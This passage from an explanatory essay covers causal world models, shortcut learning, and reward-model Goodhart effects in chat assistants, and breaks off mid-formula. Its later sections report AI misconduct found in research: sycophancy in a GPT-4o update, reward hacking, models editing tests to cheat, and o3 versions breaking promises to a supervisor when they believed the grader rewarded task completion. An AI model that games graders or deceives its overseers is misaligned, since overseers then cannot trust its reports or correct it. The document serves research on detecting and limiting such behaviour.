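Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which performs well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure performance by *regret*, written δ, which is how much less the agent earns on average than the best possible policy. If its regret is at most δ after every change in the range, an observer could use its decisions to reconstruct a causal model in which every probability satisfies:

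|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

P is the true probability that a variable takes the value v given its direct causes, and P′ is the reconstructed probability. The maximum error γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An imperfect agent's decisions may not reveal weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

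A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. An agent approaches a crossing that it can't see. It earns a point if it brakes when a pedestrian is there or drives on when nobody is. An experimenter puts a pedestrian there with probability q and otherwise leaves the crossing alone, and the agent knows q. If the usual chance of a pedestrian is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p, and the best agent starts to brake when this reaches ½. An agent that switches to braking at q = 3/8 therefore reveals that p is 1/5. If the experimenter forces the brake light on and the agent still switches at 3/8, its behaviour correctly reflects that the light doesn't make pedestrians appear.

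The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must cope with every *local intervention* on the environment, and with random mixtures of them. A local intervention fixes or shifts a variable without reference to any other variable.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. If one action were always best, the agent would have nothing to learn.
- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. This suits tasks such as classifying images but excludes ordinary driving.
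- The result holds for "almost all" tasks. The exceptions have finely tuned probabilities, for example where a change in a cause never affects the average payoff.

The theorem applies to an agent that already copes with all these changes. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent, and high accuracy on recordings doesn't satisfy its conditions. If the brake light and the braking always coincide in a set of recordings, it's impossible to tell from those recordings alone whether the driver is responding to the light or causing it to come on. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that isn't identifiable from its training data, and by their theorem it then can't perform well under the whole range of changes. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model.

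Later work removes the assumption that excludes driving, which is that an agent's actions do not affect its environment. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a similar result for agents whose actions do. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car that changes the flow of traffic and how other drivers behave. According to a summary by Bellot, Richens and Everitt in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, *General agents contain world models* (2025) starts from a different condition, low regret on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals.

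Bellot and colleagues also study what an observer can predict about a competent agent from data collected before a change. Usually the data give only a range for how much better the agent will consider one action than another. This range sometimes rules an action out, but often it doesn't. People who watch an agent only under familiar conditions therefore have limited grounds for predicting what it will do elsewhere.

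### Recent driving models in altered scenes

Driving models still have the shortcuts that de Haan and colleagues described. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes models that "drive by inertia" because they can predict the next movement from the car's own motion, with little use of the cameras. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a model can score competitively on driving using only the car's motion and navigation instructions. A good score may therefore be weak evidence that a model responds to the road.

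Changing the scene is a more direct test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared the plans of six driving policies with a pedestrian visible and with the pedestrian removed. If a policy responds properly, seeing the pedestrian should prevent collisions. For the SimLingo policy, it prevented 21 collisions and caused 30, and for DiffusionDrive it prevented 9 and caused 5. For each of the other four, it prevented at most five and caused at most five. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the number of collisions depended mostly on how far each policy planned to drive. The test used recorded scenes, in which the pedestrian could not react to the car, and the counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

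Some newer models explain their driving in words, but a correct explanation may not guide the car. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 7,285 questions about recorded scenes. The questions distinguish between things that affect the car now (such as a green light), things that could soon affect it (such as a pedestrian beside a crossing) and irrelevant things (such as a parked car). The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models trained for driving scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general models they were based on.

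Chembu and colleagues also described changes to a scene and asked the models for a new route. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan significantly better routes. Most models either overreacted or kept close to their original plan. The test included too few models to reliably detect a moderate relationship, and some of the failures may be due to the unfamiliar kind of instruction. The answers counted as correct also depend on judgement, because an AI model drafted the causal descriptions and people reviewed them, changing 46%.

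### Better data and corrections in use

When developers know which correlation is misleading, they can change the data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that has to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book is lying on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually happened in front of a white background. The robot learned to pull horizontally when it saw white, even if this made the upper book fall. It succeeded only 44% of the time. The researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, which raised the success rate to 84%.

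Combining more datasets may not help. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that robots learn shortcuts when each dataset has little variety and the datasets differ greatly from one another. For example, if each laboratory films one task in front of its own background, a robot can identify the task from the background.

Another option is to correct a robot while it works. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave the original model unchanged and train a small module to adjust its actions. When a human operator takes over, the module learns from the difference between the operator's action and the original model's. After two hours of human help, a real robot's success rate at inserting plugs into sockets rose from 10% to 53%. Retraining the original model with the same amount of help raised the rate only to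 20%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts.

The module must not see the original model's intended action, because it can learn to cancel that action and substitute its own prediction of what the operator would do. Guo and colleagues prove that the training problem is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which is too hard for a small module with few examples. In a simulated task, the original model succeeded 57.5% of the time. With the module, it succeeded 95% of the time, but only 40% when the module could see the intended action. Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion. Their proof doesn't rule out the rival diagnosis, because a larger module with many more examples might clone the operator well. They say the danger remains under either diagnosis.

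Developers can also let a driving policy practise in a simulator, where it can learn from the results of its own actions without endangering anyone. *RAD* (2025) used reinforcement learning in detailed 3D reconstructions of streets to train a policy whose collision rate was one third that of policies trained only by imitation. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also reports fewer collisions after similar training. These tests were in simulation, so the gains on real roads may differ. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and a system can learn to produce whatever causes the reward instead of what its developers wanted, as chat assistants trained on human ratings sometimes do.

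## Chat assistants trained on human ratings

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question, so companies that build chat assistants ask people to compare answers and train the assistant on their choices. The assistant learns to produce whatever raises its score, which can include features that merely tend to occur in good answers and features that people like but that don't help them.

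### How a rating becomes a reward

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, presents OpenAI's InstructGPT, from March 2022, as the standard example of this training. It has three steps:

1. Take a language model that predicts text, and train it to imitate answers that people have written.
2. Show people different answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. Train a second model, the *reward model*, to give the preferred answer a higher score.
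3. Let the assistant answer more questions, score its answers with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible.

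The second step, training the reward model, is a prediction problem. The third step is an intervention because it uses the reward model to change how the assistant writes. People compared answers from an earlier version of the assistant, and features such as length or tone were not assigned to those answers at random. A reward model can be right about nearly all of them and still be wrong about the new answers that the assistant learns to write.

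### Long answers and informative answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Suppose informativeness is a confounder that tends to make answers both longer and better. The reward model may then learn to score longer answers higher, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better.

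For example, suppose that each useful fact takes 20 words and improves an answer by one point. Among the answers that people compared, one that is 100 words longer contains five more facts and is five points better. A reward model that gives a point for every 20 words predicts people's choices as well as one that counts useful facts. But the assistant can now earn five points by repeating itself for 100 words, which is much easier than finding five more facts.

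In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used three sets of preference data to measure how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length and checked how much the reward had risen among answers of similar length. Most of the overall gain came from the assistant writing longer answers. They also trained assistants with a reward that depended only on length, which reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary reward models had achieved over imitation alone. However, the improvement was judged by another language model, which may also have been biased toward long answers.

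### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao and colleagues studied how the quality of an assistant's answers changes as the assistant gets better at scoring well. Enough human ratings to measure this would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

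They optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning, as in the third step above, or *best-of-n sampling*, where the assistant writes n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how far the assistant had moved from its starting point, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is zero if the new assistant gives every answer exactly as often as the original did, and it grows as the new assistant favours answers that the original rarely gave. With best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the average gold score starts at zero, the gold score R follows these curves:

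Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α mostly determines how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the improvement is lost. The proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls. According to the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who watched only the proxy score would notice neither the peak nor the return to the starting value.

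Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger assistant started with better answers, but their quality peaked at almost the same distance.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, so the numbers are weak evidence about today's assistants. The gold score also came from a model, so the experiments leave out the further problem that people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be good.

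Gao and colleagues also considered why quality falls. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, each extra point of proxy score brings on average this much true quality:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, so noise of this kind slows progress but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look similar in their experiments. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, where the reward model has to judge answers unlike any it was trained on. Their example is again answer length, since longer answers may really be better within the usual range but not beyond it. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, they had seen assistants write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

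Collecting new comparisons during training helps. If developers split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning implies that the final gold score rises by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, so the gain comes only from reducing the losses that β describes. In practice, new comparisons could also reduce padding, because people would see long answers that contain few facts, and length would become a weaker sign of quality in the data.

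### Proxies that wear out and proxies that never worked

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* defines its forms of the law by the average value of the goal G among cases where the proxy M exceeds some level m, written E[G | M > m]. The form depends on what happens as m rises:

| Form | Average value of the goal | Does the proxy still distinguish among the top cases? |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Yes |
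| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Less and less |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not specified |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not specified |

Suppose the proxy is the goal plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and the error has half the variance of the goal. Among cases where the proxy exceeds m, the average goal is then about two-thirds of m when m is large. This form is benign because the average goal keeps rising with m, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among these cases fades to zero.

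Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that selecting for a high proxy can become harmful if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. They suggest that with such errors, and a correlation of ρ between proxy and goal, selecting a smaller share of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. This threshold is nearly half of all cases at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99.

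The condition M > m describes choosing among existing cases, and this can hide the fact that a proxy has no effect on the goal. In the invented example about facts, the earlier assistant's longer answers were better, so E[quality | length > m] rises with m and length looks like a reliable proxy. But training can change how the assistant makes its answers longer. If it pads them, the relevant quantity is E[quality | do(length = m)], which doesn't rise with m.

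The next table compares this with an assistant that adds real facts but eventually tires its readers. The numbers are again invented.

| Words added | Reward model's score | True quality, if the words contain facts | True quality, if the words are padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 200 | +10 | +2 | 0 |

If the added words contain facts, the developer can get the full benefit by stopping at 100. If they are padding, stopping early only limits the waste, and the developer has to stop rewarding length. A few independent quality checks early in training would help distinguish these cases, because quality rises at first only when the added words contain facts. In real training, the assistant usually adds some of both.

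### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People may also deliberately reward a feature that is bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to the second, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

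The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not specifically report sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases checked for it. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong. After complaints over the weekend, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

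OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general. These were early assessments, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The accounts therefore don't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed or whether it would have caused the problem alone.

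The A/B test was randomised, so confounding can't explain why it was misleading. If it was large enough, it correctly measured the update's short-term effect on what users did and how they rated the model. But people can enjoy an answer that harms them later. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

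### Reward models that ignore misleading features

If a reward model gives points for padding, developers can try to make it ignore length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the idea that the score should stay the same if somebody changes only an irrelevant feature. For length L, this means that the expected score, E[r | do(L = l)], should be the same for every l. They can't observe the same answer at every length, so they group the training answers by length and penalise the reward model if its internal representations differ between groups. In experiments, their method reduced several biases, including length bias and sycophancy.

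Another approach, described in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, ICLR 2025), adds comparisons to the training data that use answers taken from other questions. An answer to the question asked is marked as better than an answer to another question, whatever their lengths, and two answers that were both written for other questions count as a tie. Length and formatting therefore become poor predictors of which answer wins. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. An assistant trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of comparisons on a test that adjusts for length, compared with 33.5% for one trained with the ordinary reward model.

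*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to running an experiment on each answer. A language model lists qualities that ought to matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of these better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs that differ only in features that shouldn't matter, and learns to treat them as ties. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points.

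These methods all need some way to tell which features matter. Someone has to think of length before they can penalize it, and the penalty can go too far, because a user who asks for a detailed explanation wants a longer answer. Comparing answers to different questions doesn't require a list of features, but it can't remove a bias that depends on the question, such as agreeing with whatever the user just said. A language model that rewrites answers may be wrong about which features matter or change more than it was instructed to.

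A reward model usually learns what causes people to prefer an answer, which may differ from what makes the answer good. A method that keeps only the causes of ratings can remove padding, because people don't value padding for its own sake. But if people do prefer flattery, the method will keep it, because flattery then causes high ratings.

### Mistaken beliefs and wrong objectives

A system can fail because it relies on a wrong account of what produces its goal, or because it has the wrong goal. The airline in the earlier example wanted revenue but misunderstood why it sold so few expensive tickets, and an experiment could have corrected the mistake. The hospital algorithm had the wrong goal because it was built to predict costs, and a better model of what drives costs would not have led it to the sickest patients. More causal knowledge corrects the first kind of failure, but it makes a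 system with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing that goal.

The reward model wrongly treats padding as something that makes answers better, and the assistant pads its answers because doing so raises its score. If the developers correct the reward model, padding will no longer raise the score and the assistant will probably stop doing it. That change wouldn't show whether the assistant has learned to be helpful or only to do whatever currently scores well.

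An assistant of the second kind is a *reward-seeker*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for a model that represents the process that grades it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a set of software tests or a monitor that checks the model in use. A model can value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another aim, for example by avoiding retraining. A model that pads its answers out of habit isn't a reward-seeker, because it may have no concept of a grader.

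To seek reward, a model has to work out what determines its score, so better causal knowledge makes reward-seeking possible. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

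### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can't tell from a model's ordinary behaviour whether it is seeking reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions act the same way, much as braking and the brake light always coincide in a recording. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but a model can act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. Testing the model by telling it in the prompt what the grader wants is also unreliable, because it may recognise the test and give the answer it expects the researchers to like.

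Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained the models further to change their beliefs. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what a grader rewards. The documents never showed how AI models behave, so a model could not copy that behaviour from them.

A belief about the grader alone would not have been enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader G prefers style f and the other authority D prefers the opposite, ¬f, and trained a second copy to believe the reverse. Their basic measure is:

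gap = rate of f when (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f when (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Both copies start from the same model, so the gap in their behaviour measures the causal effect of the beliefs. The gap is positive if the model acts as the grader prefers.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering every pair of authorities and three harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the grader wasn't involved, the gap between the two authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader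 was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others.

The researchers then tested honesty. To complete a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then use it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
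| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The belief that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the late version's dishonesty. The belief that the grader rewards completion did not create that dishonesty, since the late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any of these documents as it did in the first row. In a second test, where the model faced trouble unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

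This is good evidence that a model can treat honesty as something to produce when it is graded. Knowing the grader better would not have helped, because the late version did what it believed the grader wanted even when told that its developers wanted the opposite.

### How reliable the measurement is

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader, possibly because its training had not fully overcome the original model's tendencies.

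They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on coding style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

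The researchers acknowledge several limits. They studied only one o3 training run, mostly with short tasks, and training on the documents could have changed the models in other ways. One authority could have been favoured because its documents were more convincing, but this would not explain why the gap grew between versions trained on the same documents. The researchers also had to refine the documents extensively to get reliable results. If the method finds no effect in a new model, the model may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have worked.

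*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been less intense or less varied than o3's, or the documents may have been less effective. Either way, the result from one OpenAI run isn't enough to show that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seekers.

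### Why training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 run relied on automated checks, and Lambert says such training has become common. Developers still use human ratings, but they also train models on about a million tasks where software can verify the result or the model acts as an agent. Overall, reinforcement learning now takes more computing power than the initial training on text.

A simple calculation shows how this could make reward-seeking spread. Suppose that a model reasons about its grader in a share p of its attempts, that these attempts earn an average reward of r₁, and that the others earn r₀. If θ is the log odds of reasoning this way, then the effect of θ on the average reward is:

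p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Standard reinforcement learning raises θ in proportion to this quantity. If thinking about the grader earns even slightly more reward than honest effort, it becomes more common, and θ rises about 25 times as fast when p is 50% as when it is 1%. If both earn the same reward, training does not push θ in either direction. This is why Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking may be hard to train away. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks, so training has nothing to penalise. Punishing it for misbehaviour may only teach it more about what the grader checks.

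The variety of training tasks may also matter. A trick that works on one kind of task earns reward only there, while working out what the grader wants can earn reward on nearly every task. *Physics of RL* finds that, in a toy model, reasoning about reward comes to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are varied enough. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of how rare that reasoning was at the start.

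Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and hope such measurements will help to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about these pressures. Even a pressure towards reward-seeking wouldn't guarantee that reward-seeking becomes the dominant trait, since a sincere wish to do each task well also works across many tasks.

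Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. *Inoculation prompting* may help. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw in the grader is acceptable, so a model that does so is following instructions, and training doesn't reward it for going against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects. They recommend testing for reward-seeking throughout training, because a reward-seeker may also do well on the safety tests at the end.

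## Limits on what a system may do without evidence

It can take a long time to work out why a system, such as a chat assistant or a pricing program, favours an action. In the meantime, a company can set an *authority limit*, which restricts what the system may do, or how widely it may act, until a person approves the action or an experiment supports it.

Humans of Martech, the newsletter that described the marketing agent, recommends a holdout for every campaign an agent runs and a rule that no agent may extend a pattern beyond 10% of the audience until a person has reviewed the causal reasoning. Reinforcement learning researchers have proposed another limit, a penalty for departing from the base policy.

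| Limit | What it can detect | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent holdout | The combined effect of the system's actions, if the group is large enough | Harm to the people held out |
| Cap on scale | Nothing, unless chance decides who is inside the cap | Harm to people outside the cap |
| Human approval | Mistakes the reviewer knows how to recognise | Actions the reviewer rejects |
| Penalty for departing from the base policy | Nothing | Large departures from past behaviour |

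### How large a holdout needs to be

The newsletter gives no method for choosing the people in the holdout, but the comparison is fair only if they are chosen at random. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* distinguishes a permanent holdout from the control group in a single A/B test, which lasts only as long as the test. A permanent holdout goes without a series of changes, so it measures their total effect. It could show that twenty changes, each apparently harmless in its own test, have together driven customers away, but not which ones were responsible.

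Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, give the standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the difference the company wants to detect. The usual choices are z₁ = 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and z₂ = 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d. In the invented example of the welcome flow, customer value has a standard deviation of $160, so the company needs:

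To test the forecast gain of $160: 7.85 × 2 × 160² / 160² ≈ 16 per group

To detect the real loss of $4: 7.85 × 2 × 160² / 4² ≈ 25,000 per group

Equal groups require holding out half of the customers, and most companies would want to hold out fewer. With 100,000 newcomers, a 15% holdout still gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss, while a 10% holdout gives about 66%.

Real spending varies more than this. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online advertising experiments with American retailers and brokerages. At the retailers, the standard deviation of a person's spending during a campaign was typically about ten times the mean. In a representative campaign, the mean was $7 and the standard deviation $75. If customer value in the example varied as much, with a standard deviation of $1,800, the company would need about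 2,000 people per group to test the forecast and more than three million to detect the loss. Those numbers are probably too pessimistic, because most people buy nothing in a given fortnight, and spending over several years varies less relative to its mean. Still, large experiments can leave a lot of uncertainty. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, although most of the experiments reached millions of customers.

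Lifetime value also takes years to observe, so a company may want to measure something that changes sooner. In the example, the harm begins when newcomers abandon the welcome flow, and the company can count them within days. If 10% normally give up and the extra step raises this to 14%, about 1,000 newcomers per group are enough to detect the change. But the number who give up is another proxy, because it doesn't show how much those people would have spent.

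### Capping how many people an action reaches

If the company applies the step to only 10% of the 100,000 newcomers, it loses $40,000 instead of $400,000. Whether it learns anything depends on who is in the 10%. If the agent chooses them, it may pick people who already seem likely to spend a lot, and the step will look successful for the same reason that product views did.

If a system applies an action to only 10% of newcomers and chooses them at random, the other 90% serve as a holdout. This random cap has the same 66% chance of detecting the loss as a 10% holdout, because both compare 10,000 people with 90,000. But the cap puts only 10,000 newcomers through the harmful step, instead of 90,000. A random cap is therefore the safer way to introduce an untested action, while a small holdout suits an action that has already passed a test.

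A cap on how many customers each pattern affects doesn't limit the patterns' combined effect. If an agent acts on 30 patterns, each for a different random tenth of customers, the average customer is affected by three of them. Some actions are also too dangerous to try on anyone. In the invented figures for pneumonia patients with asthma, 5% die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. Sending home a random tenth of 1,000 such patients would cause about 20 extra deaths.

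### What human reviewers catch

The doctors on the pneumonia project could spot the asthma mistake because they knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma. A marketing manager may know much less about why customers view a product. The agent could say that the product introduces newcomers to the rest of the range, and that explanation would fit the company's records as well as the true one.

The evidence on human review comes from other kinds of decision. Claude Code, a programming assistant, asks users for permission before running certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. This high rate is not in itself a failure, since most of the commands are probably safe. Hyrax reports further Anthropic figures on dangerous commands, of which testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early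 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that people who must approve many requests stop paying close attention. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was explaining why it had replaced many of these requests with automatic checks. Users reject 39% of the assistant's plans, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans more carefully than single commands, though they may also reject plans for reasons of taste. Still, reviewers would probably be more careful if a company asked them for a few decisions about whole campaigns rather than hundreds about individual messages.

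Expertise may not stop people from following unfair advice either. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow the system's advice whether or not its designers had made it fair. The researchers concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

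Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is a form of *overreliance*. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into two main groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, while others help them understand the system and how reliable it is, for example through explanations. An explanation of the agent's reasoning could make a false causal claim more convincing. A reviewer needs to know whether the people who received the action were chosen at random, how many people were in each group, and whether the results include those who left.

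Historical records can't make up for a missing experiment. In Lewis and Rao's example, an advertisement costs half a cent to show to one person and earns $30 from each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who saw it were 10 percentage points more likely to buy anyway, that difference would be 600 times as large as the effect the advertiser is looking for. Gordon and colleagues could not reliably remove such differences even with thousands of facts about each Facebook user. A reviewer can notice that a campaign has no valid comparison group and refuse to extend it, but can't work out its effect by studying the records more carefully.

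### Penalising departures from the base policy

A person can't review every change a system makes to its behaviour during training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes a penalty that discourages a system from moving into situations where its proxy may no longer track the intended goal.

One definition of *reward hacking* starts with a proxy that is correlated with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes measures that were never related to the goal and policies that are mediocre but still better than the base policy.

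Their Theorem 5.1 gives a minimum for how much the true reward improves:

[J(π, R) − J(π_b, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_b, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) }

- π is the new policy and π_b is the base policy.
- R is the true reward and R̃ is the proxy. J is the average reward a policy earns, with later rewards counting for less.
- σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Dividing by them expresses both gains in standard deviations.
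- r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and must be positive.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take there.

If μ(s, a) is the share of time a policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later times again counting for less, then:

χ² = Σ [μ_π(s, a) − μ_b(s, a)]² / μ_b(s, a)

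For example, suppose 20% of customers view a product under the base policy and all customers count as being in the same situation. Raising the share to 60% gives a divergence of 1, and raising it to 100% gives a divergence of 4.

Now suppose that the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. The guaranteed change in the true reward is:

Divergence of 1: (1 − √(0.36 × 1)) / 0.8 = 0.5

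Divergence of 4: (1 − √(0.36 × 4)) / 0.8 = −0.25

In the first case, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. In the second, the theorem does not guarantee a gain and allows a loss of up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The theorem guarantees a gain only when the divergence is below about 2.8. Another result in the paper implies that a proxy gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 1, so the first case is the best possible.

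The proof separates the proxy into a part that varies with the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r². A policy with divergence χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a tighter bound. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least:

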